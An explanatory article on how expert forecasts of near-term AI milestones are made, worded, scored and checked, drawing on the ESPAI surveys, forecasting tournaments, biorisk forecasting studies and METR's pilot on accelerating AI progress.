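# Expert forecasts of near-term AI milestones: how they are made and how accurate they have been

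## What a milestone forecast is

A milestone forecast is an estimate of how likely AI is to be able to do a particular thing by a particular date. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts collected such forecasts from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) calculated from the answers that several milestones had at least an even chance of being within AI's reach by 2028. These included building a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tuning a large language model (training an existing model further to improve it at some task).

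The website forecast has four parts: a task, a success condition, a date and a probability. The task is to code an entire payment-processing site. The success condition is that the task be "feasible", which AI Impacts defined for its respondents as meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could build it in under a year if it chose to. The date is 2028, and the probability is at least 50%. Changing any of these makes a different forecast. Under this definition, AI would reach the milestone in 2026 if a lab were able to produce the site then, even if no lab did. A forecast that shops will actually take money through AI-built sites would deserve a later date or a lower probability, because someone must also decide to trust the sites. Judging whether AI has met the milestone requires a close reading of the full task description, since "payment website" is only shorthand for it.

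The figure "50% by 2028" is an aggregate forecast, meaning one calculated from many people's answers. Each respondent saw only four of the survey's 39 tasks, so each task drew around 250 estimates. Respondents each gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and Grace and colleagues calculated one curve from all the pairs. The 2028 figure comes from that curve, so it may not match any single respondent's answer.

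### Why forecasters ask about concrete tasks

AI Impacts also asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The aggregate forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The answer matters far more than any website, but nobody will know for a long time whether 2047 was a good estimate, and people may well disagree then about what counts as every task.

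A forecast about a payment website can be checked within five years, and some organisers have chosen even shorter periods. For AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), 421 people answered a questionnaire between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Among other things, they forecast the best score that AI would reach by the end of 2025 on RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems from the evaluation group METR. Within about a year, the organisers could compare every answer with the actual result.

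Forecasts about concrete tasks therefore provide a test of forecasters, which the field badly needs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND overview, lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of forecasting in this area. Language models drafted the overview, and human researchers revised and fact-checked it. It also attributes part of the disagreement over dates for human-level AI to people meaning different things by the term. This is less of a problem for concrete questions, such as one about a website.

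Results on the small questions are only limited evidence about the large one. If the researchers who said 2047 turn out to have predicted coding milestones years too late, that is some reason to suspect that 2047 is too late as well. But someone who judges well how fast coding tools will improve may judge badly how soon a machine could replace a surgeon, and a group could expect software milestones too late and robotics milestones too early. Still, the small questions are the only way to check these forecasters' judgment before the long-range dates arrive.

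Milestones are also useful for planning. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to decide in advance which observable events should make them reconsider their plans, such as AI completing multiweek software projects on its own. Planners can use a forecast of such an event to estimate how long their current assumptions may hold.

### Where the forecasts come from

Surveys of researchers, like ESPAI, go to people who have published in the field and know the technology and how it has progressed. Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, and her colleagues acknowledge that expertise in AI research doesn't make someone a good forecaster, and that specialists in other subjects have often forecast poorly. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that policy rests on guesses about the future in any case, so the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are worth having. She adds that readers should treat the numbers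 as rough estimates.

Panels and tournaments recruit their members and usually put the same questions to different kinds of people. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with subject experts and "superforecasters", people who had made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics and economics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the standing panel the institute has run since 2025, which surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public every month. Repeating questions to a known group shows when opinion changed. Some of the questions put to such panels are not about milestones. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days and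 weeks, outdoes every software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. One reader replied that this summary misreported the responses. The scenario also combines several achievements, so if AI managed the software but not the novels, it would be hard to say who had been right.

Anyone can take part in open forecasting platforms. Metaculus, the best known, publishes questions, collects probabilities that users can revise as news comes in, and combines them. On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if the event happens, so the price serves as a probability. Because platforms run continuously, they capture changes in opinion that an annual survey would miss. Grace and colleagues note that the median Metaculus date for human-level AI dropped from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 by 2025. But participants are self-selected, and an outsider usually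 cannot tell how much any of them knows.

Finally, some individuals publish forecasts under their own names, and some writers set out a whole scenario. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put a 60% chance on an AI system being able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) counts this prediction among the best evidence that AI progress will accelerate. *AI 2027* is an example of a scenario. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* summarizes the scenario's worldview as one where automating AI research leads to a surge in capabilities and then to a range of risks. A forecast by a single author can come with connected reasons, unlike an average of 250 answers. But the pundits we hear from are not a random sample, and people remember the bold predictions that came true. Company leaders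 also have products to sell and money to raise. It is therefore useful to go back over a fixed set of named predictions, as Todd (2026) did in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, with a set that included his own.

### Curves, dates and rules

A careful forecaster will have a view about more than one year. A researcher might give the website a 10% chance of being feasible by 2025, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2035. Those three points suggest a rising curve that shows, for each year, the probability that AI will have reached the milestone by then. Statisticians call this curve a cumulative distribution function. It can never fall, because a milestone reached by 2028 has also been reached by 2029. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues had to discard 12 responses that broke this rule from their 2019 survey of researchers (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). Fitting a smooth curve to three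 points and combining many people's curves into one both involve choices that affect the result, as Adamczewski points out about ESPAI (*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, 2024).

The 50% date is the year at which the curve crosses one half. A forecaster with a 50% date of 2028 thinks the milestone is as likely to come after 2028 as by then, and does not necessarily expect it in 2028. Two forecasters can share a 50% date and still disagree a great deal. One may be nearly sure that the milestone will come between 2027 and 2029, while the other would not be surprised by 2024 or 2045.

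Probability curves handle near misses better than forecasts for a single date. Zhang and colleagues describe a forecaster who thinks an event is likely by 7 July, but it happens on 14 July. Judged only on 7 July, the forecast was bad, although most people would call it close, especially if the forecaster made it a year ahead. A curve also gives a probability for 14 July.

A milestone forecast is useful only if people can agree on whether the event has happened. Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding this, and they specify what counts, by when, and according to which source. Even experienced question writers find them hard to get right. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions. A human expert also reviewed 100 of the questions written by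 the paper's own system and found that three had no usable answer. For one, a US government shutdown had stopped data collection, and for the other two, the permitted sources did not publish the required figures. An ESPAI task has a description and a definition of "feasible" but no named source or judge, so whoever checks it later has to decide whether the milestone was met.

### Scoring a forecast

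The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, the squared distance between the probability and what happened:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p - o)^2$$

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25. The score over many questions is the average of the individual scores. Because the errors are squared, forecasters do best, on average, by giving the probability they really believe. If an event has a 70% chance, forecasting 70% has an expected score of 0.21, while forecasting 100% has an expected score of 0.30.

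Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibrated forecasts can still be of little use. Of the 1,499 questions that Bosse and colleagues generated, mostly on politics, markets and world events, about 29% resolved "yes". Someone who knew only this and answered 29% every time would have been almost perfectly calibrated and would have scored about 0.21. The AI model Gemini 3 Pro did better on the same questions, scoring 0.134, because it gave higher probabilities to the likelier events.

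A single outcome is very little evidence of whether a 70% forecast was good. The forecast implies that the event will fail to happen three times in ten, so one failure is consistent with it. Bosse and colleagues point out that the right answer to a forecasting question is a probability, but we observe only a single draw from it. If a series of independent events each have a true chance of 70%, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%, the better forecaster's expected advantage in squared error is only 0.01 per question, against random variation of about 0.09. It takes roughly 340 questions before the expected lead is twice its standard error, a common rough standard for ruling out luck.

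No survey of AI milestones comes near that number, and the milestones are not independent. The same few models, trained on the same growing stock of chips, may reach a dozen of them in one year, so one surprise about the pace of AI can make a dozen forecasts look wrong at once.

Larger errors take fewer results to detect. A person who gives 1% to something that then happens scores 0.98, and even one such result is a fair reason to doubt that person's judgment. Whole curves can also be checked, because if a group's curves are well calibrated, about half of the milestones should arrive before their 50% dates and about one in ten before their 10% dates. If nearly all of them arrive early, the curves were probably too late. But because the milestones share causes, thirty early arrivals are weaker evidence of this than thirty independent ones would be.

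### The researcher surveys, 2016 to 2024

Zhang and colleagues knew of 19 surveys that asked experts when machines will match people, the earliest from 1972. The most important series for near-term milestones began with a survey by Grace and other collaborators, who collected answers from 352 researchers between 3 May and 28 June 2016. Zhang and colleagues ran a related survey from 16 September to 13 October 2019, and sent a corrected version in March 2020 to people whose questionnaire had lacked some questions. They received 524 responses, of which 296 were usable for the forecasts. They also contacted all 352 people from 2016 again and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers, which gave them a rare chance to see how the same people's forecasts had changed.

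AI Impacts repeated its survey between 12 June and 3 August 2022, with 738 respondents from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The 2023 round ran from 5 to 24 October and surveyed authors from six venues, which explains most of the increase to 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes its questions as nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022. Of the 39 tasks, 32 had the same wording as in 2022, so a change in the forecast date for one of those tasks cannot come from a change in its description. A fourth round followed in 2024, and at the end of October 2025 Grace was still describing its results as "coming soon".

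## How milestones are chosen and worded

### The tasks on the ESPAI list

AI Impacts added seven of the survey's 39 tasks in 2023 and carried over the rest from earlier rounds. Grace and colleagues kept every task from 2016, including any they thought AI had already achieved. This lets readers compare the rounds, but some descriptions are now dated. One about sorting long lists refers respondents to "Neural GPUs", a network design from 2015.

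The older tasks cover translation, speech, games, robots, mathematics, songs and fiction. Most compare AI with a person, whose skill level varies by task. AI must match the median clothing shop employee at folding laundry, the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition, and a novice at an unfamiliar computer game. Several tasks also restrict how the AI may learn. In Go, for example, it must beat the best players after training on only as many games as they have played, so the task tests how much AI can learn from little experience. According to the question, DeepMind's AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while the champion Lee Sedol had probably played 50,000.

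The seven new tasks are closer to paid work and to AI research. The AI must finish each one without further human input.

| Task | What the AI starts with | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Payment website | A set of specifications | Build a site from scratch that can handle payments, including frontend, backend and secure payment integration |
| Fine-tuning | A one-sentence description | Download an open-source language model and improve its result on a benchmark metric chosen beforehand |
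| Security flaw | A one-sentence description | Find and patch a flaw in an open-source project with over 100,000 users |
| Replication | A study from a leading machine-learning conference | Replicate it to the standards of the ML Reproducibility Challenge |
| Research paper | A one-sentence research question in machine learning | Run a relevant study and write a paper that a leading conference could accept |
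| House wiring | A one-sentence description, plus whatever a human would be told about the house | Physically install the electrical wiring in a new home |
| Unsolved mathematics | A list of long-standing open problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems | Solve one |

Some of these milestones are easier to meet than their short names suggest. Any improvement on the chosen metric counts as successful fine-tuning, however small, and any security flaw counts, even a trivial one. It is unclear how hard the mathematics task is, because the AI needs to solve only one problem and the Millennium Prize problems are just an example of what the list might contain. A respondent who pictured the Riemann hypothesis was forecasting something very different from one who pictured the easiest problem on a long list. AI Impacts tested its new questions in interviews with AI researchers and students. These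 interviews should catch confusing wording, but they are less likely to catch wording that everyone finds clear and interprets differently.

### What "feasible" leaves out

In the survey, a task is "feasible" when a top lab could do it within a year if it chose to. The forecasts therefore leave out whether any lab will choose to do the task and when it will actually be done, which a casual reader might expect them to cover.

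It is much easier to show that an ESPAI forecast was too late than that it was too early, because no lab has to attempt the task. A successful demonstration proves that a task is feasible, and probably that it was feasible some months earlier, since the lab needed time to build the system. If researchers forecast a task for 2028 and AI does it in 2025, the forecast was too late. But if they forecast it for 2024 and nobody has done it by 2026, the forecast may have been too early, or labs may have been busy with something else. A tally of confirmed cases will therefore lean towards forecasts that were too late, even if both errors are equally common.

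The only limit on cost in the task questions is what a very rich lab could afford in a year. The same survey's questions about whole occupations were stricter and required machines to do the work "better and more cheaply than human workers". A payment website that took a million dollars of computing would therefore count for the task question, as would one made by a system that the lab had built only for payment websites. A public chatbot's success is enough to show that the milestone has been met, but its failure doesn't rule that out.

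The milestone doesn't depend on adoption either. It would be met once a robot could wire a house, even if building regulations might forbid robots from doing so for decades afterward.

The one-year allowance matters most for the nearest milestones. If a task becomes feasible in January 2028, the finished system might not appear until the end of that year. A year is a fifth of the forecast period for a researcher answering in 2023 about 2028, but negligible for a forecast of 2060.

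### The payment website, case by case

Anyone who wants to know whether AI has reached the payment-website milestone soon runs into cases that the description leaves open.

A shop needs an account with a bank or payment company before it can take cards, and opening one usually requires a legal identity. If a person gives the AI the account keys along with the specifications, the site should count, because the description puts no limit on what the specifications contain. If a person has to step in partway through to pass an identity check, that is further human input, and on a literal reading the attempt fails. That reading is harsh, because it would also fail an AI that stopped to ask which currencies the shop accepts, a question a good human contractor would ask.

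If the AI connects the site to an existing payment provider such as Stripe, the site should pass. The description asks for "payment integration", which normally means connecting to somebody else's service, and most human developers would do the same, though "from scratch" could be read as ruling this out. Allowing an existing provider makes the milestone far easier than building the system that moves money between banks, which a respondent in a hurry could easily have had in mind. Grace and colleagues' own summary of the task, "coding an entire payment processing site from scratch", could be taken either way.

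The payment integration must be secure, so a site that leaks card numbers fails, but it is less clear how secure the site has to be. AI Impacts named an outside standard for the replication task, the ML Reproducibility Challenge, but none for the website. Most human developers would fail if the site had to be flawless. A sensible judge would probably ask whether a competent professional would be comfortable putting the site online, though two such judges might still disagree about a particular site.

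The hardest case is an AI that produces a good site one time in five. The description gives no success rate, although others on the list do: AI must beat the best StarCraft 2 players in at least half of its games, and must prove publishable theorems "routinely". Since cost is no object, a lab could simply run the AI many times. If attempts succeed independently with probability 0.2, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is

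$$1 - 0.8^n$$

The chance that at least one attempt produces a working site is 67% for five attempts and about 99% for twenty, but the lab still has to pick out the good site. If automatic tests can do that, the whole process runs without a person and arguably meets the milestone's description, but it doesn't if a programmer must inspect all twenty sites. Few shop owners would say that an AI that usually fails can build their website. A strict judge and a lenient one could therefore agree on all the facts and still date the same milestone a year or more apart.

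### Scores, public events and official declarations

Organisers who want fewer arguments of this kind can ask for forecasts of a benchmark score. Once they have fixed the test, the date and the source of the results, the answer is a number. But a score may be a poorer guide to how well AI does useful work. In a forecasting study that METR ran in 2025, one participant expected AI developers to end up training towards RE-Bench's small, fixed set of machine-learning problems, even unintentionally, so that scores would rise without a broad gain in skill. Another doubted that RE-Bench captured novelty and open-ended planning, which matter a great deal in research. A described task like the payment website is harder to judge but much closer to something people want done.

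Forecasters can also choose a public event as the milestone. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* collects questions from Metaculus and from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, including when AI-written books will reach the New York Times fiction bestseller list and when an AI-created song will enter the Billboard Global 200. ESPAI has similar milestones but requires only a book or song *good enough* to get there. When the milestone is the event itself, a published chart settles most of the question and nobody has to judge literary quality, though someone must still establish that AI did the writing, which a publisher may prefer to hide. But the event is only indirect evidence of what AI can write, because bestseller lists also depend on marketing and on what readers will tolerate. A poor AI novel could reach the list as a curiosity, while a good one could miss it because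 shops refused to stock it.

A company's official declaration seems even easier to check. On 1 July 2025, Metaculus (2025) opened a question on when Google would first report that an AI system had reached either of two risk levels for machine-learning research. Six forecasters predicted February 2029 for both levels. A matching market, Manifold's *When will a Google AI system achieve an "Autonomy level 1"*, reproduces Google's definitions. A model reaches "autonomy level 1" if it can fully automate AI research and development at a cost competitive with that of people who use AI tools. It reaches "uplift level 1" if it can make, or has already made, AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast.

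A Metaculus moderator only has to read Google's reports to resolve the question, but Google has to make the difficult judgment. When the company assessed its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, it had no dedicated test for the uplift level, so it reasoned that a model so far behind experts on RE-Bench probably couldn't speed up research much. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the policy that sets these levels, acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". For machine-learning research, the company may also use information about how much AI is speeding up its own work, which outsiders can't see. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the policy, criticises its reliance on internal judgment with little outside accountability. Google also takes on extra safety reviews when it declares that a model has reached a critical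 level, so it has some reason to delay doing so.

The company can change the levels as well. Google DeepMind (2025) announced sharper definitions in September 2025, less than three months after the Metaculus question opened, and its later reports use the names "automation" and "acceleration" instead of "autonomy" and "uplift". Whoever resolves the question will have to decide whether these are still the levels the forecasters had in mind. A companion Metaculus question covers Google's levels for "instrumental reasoning", but the contents list of the April 2026 framework has a heading for stealth and situational awareness and none for instrumental reasoning. That question could end up with no level to resolve against, even if the forecasters are right about the technology.

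In October 2026 FutureSearch, a company that produces forecasts with AI, noted that the report on Google's Gemini 4 Argon model marked both research levels as not reached, and gave a 31% chance that Google would report reaching one by the end of 2027. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". FutureSearch gave a 43% chance that this met the milestone it was tracking, which required an "autonomous" system. OpenAI's public announcement didn't settle whether the intern was autonomous.

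### Milestones that feed a risk estimate

Some organisers start from a danger and look for the AI ability that would most change their estimate of it. Williams, Righetti and colleagues did this for epidemics in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), surveying 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute. According to the institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 78% of the experts had a doctorate. About 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

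Participants estimated the probability that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again under 13 scenarios about what language models could do. In one scenario, AI tested in the first quarter of 2026 matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The median expert's estimate was 0.3% with no scenario assumed and 1.5% under this one.

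Most participants expected this milestone after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then gave the test to virologists and to AI models, and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey. Most of the forecasts were therefore at least five years too late, though the work that would answer the question was, in effect, already under way.

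This also undermines the 0.3%. If *E* is the epidemic and *M* is AI reaching the milestone by early 2026, then anyone whose probabilities are consistent must satisfy

$$P(E) \geq P(M) \times P(E \mid M)$$

The chance that both the milestone (*M*) and an epidemic (*E*) happen can't exceed the chance of an epidemic. Someone who gave 0.3% for *E* and 1.5% for *E* given *M* could have put at most 0.3/1.5, or 20%, on the milestone. This is only a guide, because the published figures are medians and the same expert need not have given both. An expert who had known about o3 would have had no reason to stay at 0.3%.

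The experts' estimate need not now be 1.5%. An expert who expected the milestone in the 2030s and was asked to imagine it in 2026 would reasonably infer that AI in general had progressed much faster than expected, including in ways the test doesn't measure. Part of the rise may reflect that inference rather than the danger of good answers to virology questions. If AI passes the test early but laboratory work remains as hard for beginners as before, much of the rise no longer applies.

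A later trial by Active Site, a nonprofit, tested laboratory skills. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Half had the internet, and half had the internet and the language models of summer 2025. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 experts and superforecasters to predict the result. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete all three tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, or about five people and four. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a modest benefit from AI, but the result was far from the benefit forecasters expected. Their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 then fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

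So within a year, forecasters in the same field underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how useful it would be as a laboratory assistant. Someone who saw only the test result would have raised their estimate of the risk, while someone who saw only the trial would have lowered it. If a policy depends on a milestone, I think the practical one is the better choice, even though checking it takes eight weeks and a laboratory.

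### A threefold acceleration of AI progress

METR's 2025 pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute concerned a milestone that is much harder to define. METR wanted to know how likely AI progress was to triple in speed once AI could do AI research, and which test results would change people's minds about it. Eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters took part.

The definition uses "effective compute", a single number that combines gains from computing power and from better algorithms. Its growth between two models is the factor by which developers would have had to increase the older model's computing power to match the newer model using the older algorithms, given about three months to adapt them. If the newer model used twice the computing power and its algorithms were twice as efficient, effective compute grew fourfold. METR asked for the probability that, in some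 two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as it did from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

This is more extreme than "three times as fast" may sound, because the yearly growth factor is cubed rather than tripled. If effective compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would grow by a factor of 4⁶, or 4,096, over six years. Fitting that growth into two years takes a factor of 64 each year. No single benchmark can compare models so far apart in ability. METR's definition relies instead on an imaginary panel of experts who judge the models' relative economic value, which makes the question usable for comparing opinions but very awkward to resolve.

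The median expert gave the acceleration a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Participants then gave new estimates under several assumptions. When they assumed that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the experts' median barely moved, to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Assuming that AI beat people on RE-Bench's day-long problems made little difference to either group, because many participants already expected it by 2027. Reaching a milestone that forecasters already consider almost certain can't raise their estimates much, so a milestone is informative only if they are unsure it will be reached.

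The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including global energy use doubling or halving within a year and a higher risk of disasters on the scale of COVID. The experts' medians were all above 18%, and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained.

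Participants' written reasons suggest that they interpreted a threefold acceleration differently. The experts generally took it to mean that human-level AI had arrived, while the superforecasters were divided. This can explain some of the disagreement under the assumption of acceleration, but not the gap that existed before METR introduced that assumption. Many superforecasters also thought that physical limits and human intervention would prevent such rapid change, whatever AI could do. There were eighteen participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so another group could easily have produced different medians.

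## Who is asked, and how the question is put

For the 2023 ESPAI, AI Impacts tried to write to every researcher who had published in 2022 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. A rule like this stops the organisers from picking people whose opinions they like. It also defines experts by where they publish, so it includes a student with one co-authored paper but leaves out an engineer who builds coding assistants and never publishes.

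### From 20,066 addresses to 250 answers

Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. About 1,600 messages bounced. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%, and nearly all of them finished the survey.

AI Impacts first ran a pilot to test whether payment would raise the response rate. It offered $50 to 1,003 people chosen at random and nothing to another 1,003. After four days, the response rate was substantially higher among those offered money, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about AI risk would have no special reason to accept. AI Impacts then sent at least four reminders.

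The median respondent took about 16 minutes, which makes $50 generous pay. In that time, respondents gave three numbers for each of four tasks and also answered questions about human-level AI, its effects and its dangers, so few can have spent more than a minute or two on the question about the payment website.

A computer picked each person's four tasks at random. Each task received around 250 usable answers, and would have received about 285 if everyone had given usable ones. Because of the random assignment, the people who forecast laundry-folding and those who forecast fine-tuning are samples of the same population, so a difference between the two dates can't come from roboticists choosing one question over the other. It also means that most of the people forecasting what robots will do don't work on robots.

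Grace and colleagues removed 555 contradictory answers, from about 200 people, in which the probability fell over time, such as 60% within ten years but 40% within twenty. Other respondents may have treated the three periods as shares of a total and written, say, 20%, 30% and 50%. Because such rising numbers could also be a real forecast, the team discarded answers that added up to 100% only if the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere. This removed another 117 answers. The team also removed 568 incomplete answers and 116 that lacked a usable year or probability. Altogether, the filters removed nearly 8% of the 17,793 answers about milestones of all kinds.

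The team adjusted other answers. When a question asked for a number of years and someone typed "2033", the team read it as ten years. They recorded "never" as 100 million years, which kept the firmest sceptics in the average.

### The 85% who did not reply

People who ignored the invitation could distort the result far more than a few muddled answers. Let *r* be the response rate, *m*₁ the average answer among respondents, and *m*₀ the average that everyone else would have given. The survey's average then differs from the average of all the researchers by

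$$(1 - r)(m_1 - m_0)$$

Suppose 15% of the researchers contacted reply to a survey, and on average they give the payment website milestone a 70% chance by some year. If those who didn't reply would have said 60%, the average for the whole group would be 61.5%, so the survey overstates it by 8.5 percentage points. Contacting twice as many researchers would not reduce this error if the same share replied.

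Nobody can observe what non-respondents would have forecast, so Grace and colleagues compared the two groups using public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the overall rate, and people in Asia at 84%.

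The shortfall in Asia is the easiest to correct for. Respondents who had been undergraduates there expected AI to outperform humans at every task 11 years sooner than the others did, and they gave about 39% of the answers to that question. Giving them their proper share would bring the date forward by roughly a year at most. The shortage of industry researchers is more troubling for near-term milestones, since people inside companies are more likely to have used models that the public hasn't seen. Grace and colleagues found that most demographic traits had no significant link to people's views of human-level AI, but they didn't report the same check for the website or wiring milestones.

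Views about AI may also affect who opens the email, even among people of the same age, region and employer. The evidence on this is less direct. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive, so enthusiasts for the subject can't have made up most of the sample. But 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link where they could explain why. Tens of thousands had received the invitation, and twelve used the link. According to AI Impacts' answers to critics, two of the twelve objected to the consequences they expected from such research. Twelve responses are too few to estimate anything, and people who explain a refusal are hardly typical of those who refuse.

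AI Impacts defends the 15% response rate as normal for a survey of this size. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate was only about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. A later survey of AI researchers with a similar recruiting method had a 4% response rate. These comparisons show that the organisers did a competent job, but not that the people who didn't reply agreed with those who did.

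In the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an illustrated summary of the results, one reader estimated that the rewards cost about $138,000 and suggested offering $100 to a random 4,000 researchers instead. The same money would pay about 1,390 of them, a response rate of 35%. The multiplier in the formula above would drop from 0.85 to 0.65. This would remove about a quarter of the bias if the two groups differed as much as before, but each task would have half as many answers. Katja Grace has suggested a variation, paying some respondents much more than $50 and using the results to estimate the bias, which might be more informative. If people who respond only for a large reward give the same forecasts as everyone else, the bias is probably small.

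In 2023, AI Impacts added four venues to the two from which it had invited authors the year before, which could also have distorted comparisons between the two surveys. The added venues seem to have made little difference. On 30 of the 32 older tasks, their authors' 50% dates were within seven months of those from the original two venues.

### The 2024 round

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that the fourth ESPAI had 1,580 respondents, again authors at top AI venues. AI Impacts calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which is hard to reconcile with the 2,778 respondents in its own previous round. The organisers kept the design apart from a few additional questions and small changes to the emails and to outdated task descriptions. If they also kept the 39 tasks and asked each person about four, each task would have drawn about 140 answers.

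The long delay before publication is a bigger problem than the smaller sample, although it hardly matters for a question about 2050. When researchers expected a milestone within a year or two, much of the forecast period had passed before anyone outside the project could read the forecast.

### The same task, asked two ways

AI Impacts assigns each respondent at random to one of two question forms and keeps to it throughout the survey. A fixed-years question names dates and asks for probabilities. A fixed-probabilities question names probabilities and asks for dates. For the payment website, the two look like this, with invented answers:

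| Form | What the respondent must say | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed years | How likely the task is to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years | 70%, 90%, 99% |
| Fixed probabilities | How many years until the chance that it is feasible reaches 10%, 50% and 90% | 2, 6 and 20 years |

The form of a question can change forecasts a great deal. Some questions fix the years and ask for probabilities, while others fix the probabilities and ask for years. Both ask for points on the same rising curve, so the choice shouldn't affect the forecast. But when Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 about AI that outperforms humans at every task, the combined forecast of the 837 people given fixed years reached a 50% chance after 34 years, compared with 17 years for the 875 given fixed probabilities. The survey assigned the forms at random, so differences between the groups' members are very unlikely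 to explain the gap. The published date of 2047 comes from pooling the two groups' answers.

Fixed-years questions also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues report the effect without explaining it. The dates in the question may influence the answer. The human-level question asks about 10, 20 and 40 years, so respondents may conclude that the organisers consider ten years soon and give it a low probability. Respondents who have to supply the dates themselves get no such hint.

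The fixed-years form has another defect for near-term milestones. Its first date is ten years away, so respondents who received it in 2023 gave no direct estimate for 2028. A respondent who gave the payment website a 90% chance by 2033 might have had a 50% date of 2024 or of 2031. The statement that researchers gave the website an even chance by 2028 therefore depends, for about half of the respondents, on how the analysts drew the curve before 2033.

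Between 2022 and 2023, researchers came to expect human-level AI sooner, although it is unclear whether they meant 2040 or 2057. In 2022 the pooled 50% date was 37 years away, further off than either question form gave in 2023. Among respondents given fixed-probabilities questions alone, the date also moved much closer, by more than chance would explain.

### All tasks and all occupations

Changing what people are asked to imagine can affect their answers even more. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others when every *occupation* would be fully automatable by the same standard. The 50% dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. An occupation consists of tasks, or is perhaps one large task, so a machine that can do every task should be able, or nearly able, to do every job. Yet the occupation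 date has been more than sixty years later in every round that included both questions and has published results.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why people gave later dates for occupations than for tasks, but they note that only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question also came after respondents had given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Anyone who has just pictured such a job will probably give a late date for all occupations, while someone asked about "every task" may have no particular task in mind.

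The team also made a third estimate by asking respondents how far AI in their own field had come towards human ability during their time in it, then projecting the same pace forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years from the task question and far from the 93 from the occupation question. That is some reason to prefer the earlier date, though many fields are methods, such as reinforcement learning, for which "human level" has no clear meaning.

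Forecasts from different organisers may not be comparable, because their questions can measure different things. *Introducing LEAP* gives a disputed figure of 23% for the "rapid" scenario. The question asked what percentage of LEAP's panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best description of events. Someone who is sure that progress will be moderate may still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid, while putting the probability of rapid progress close to 0%.

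### A tournament, a panel and open platforms

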